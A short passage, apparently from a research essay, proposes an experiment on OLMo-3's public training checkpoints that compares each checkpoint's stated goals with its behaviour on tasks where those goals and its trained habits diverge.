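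None of these checkpoint studies compared a model's stated goal with the same checkpoint's behaviour on a task where that goal would make a difference. Studies that track both through training seem rare, if any exist. Researchers could run one on OLMo-3's public checkpoints by asking each checkpoint for its goals in many separate conversations and giving it tasks in which the stated goal and the trained habits call for different actions. If the stated goal became stable only after the habits had formed, and from then on predicted what the model did in those tasks, the order would match the one the argument from habits requires.
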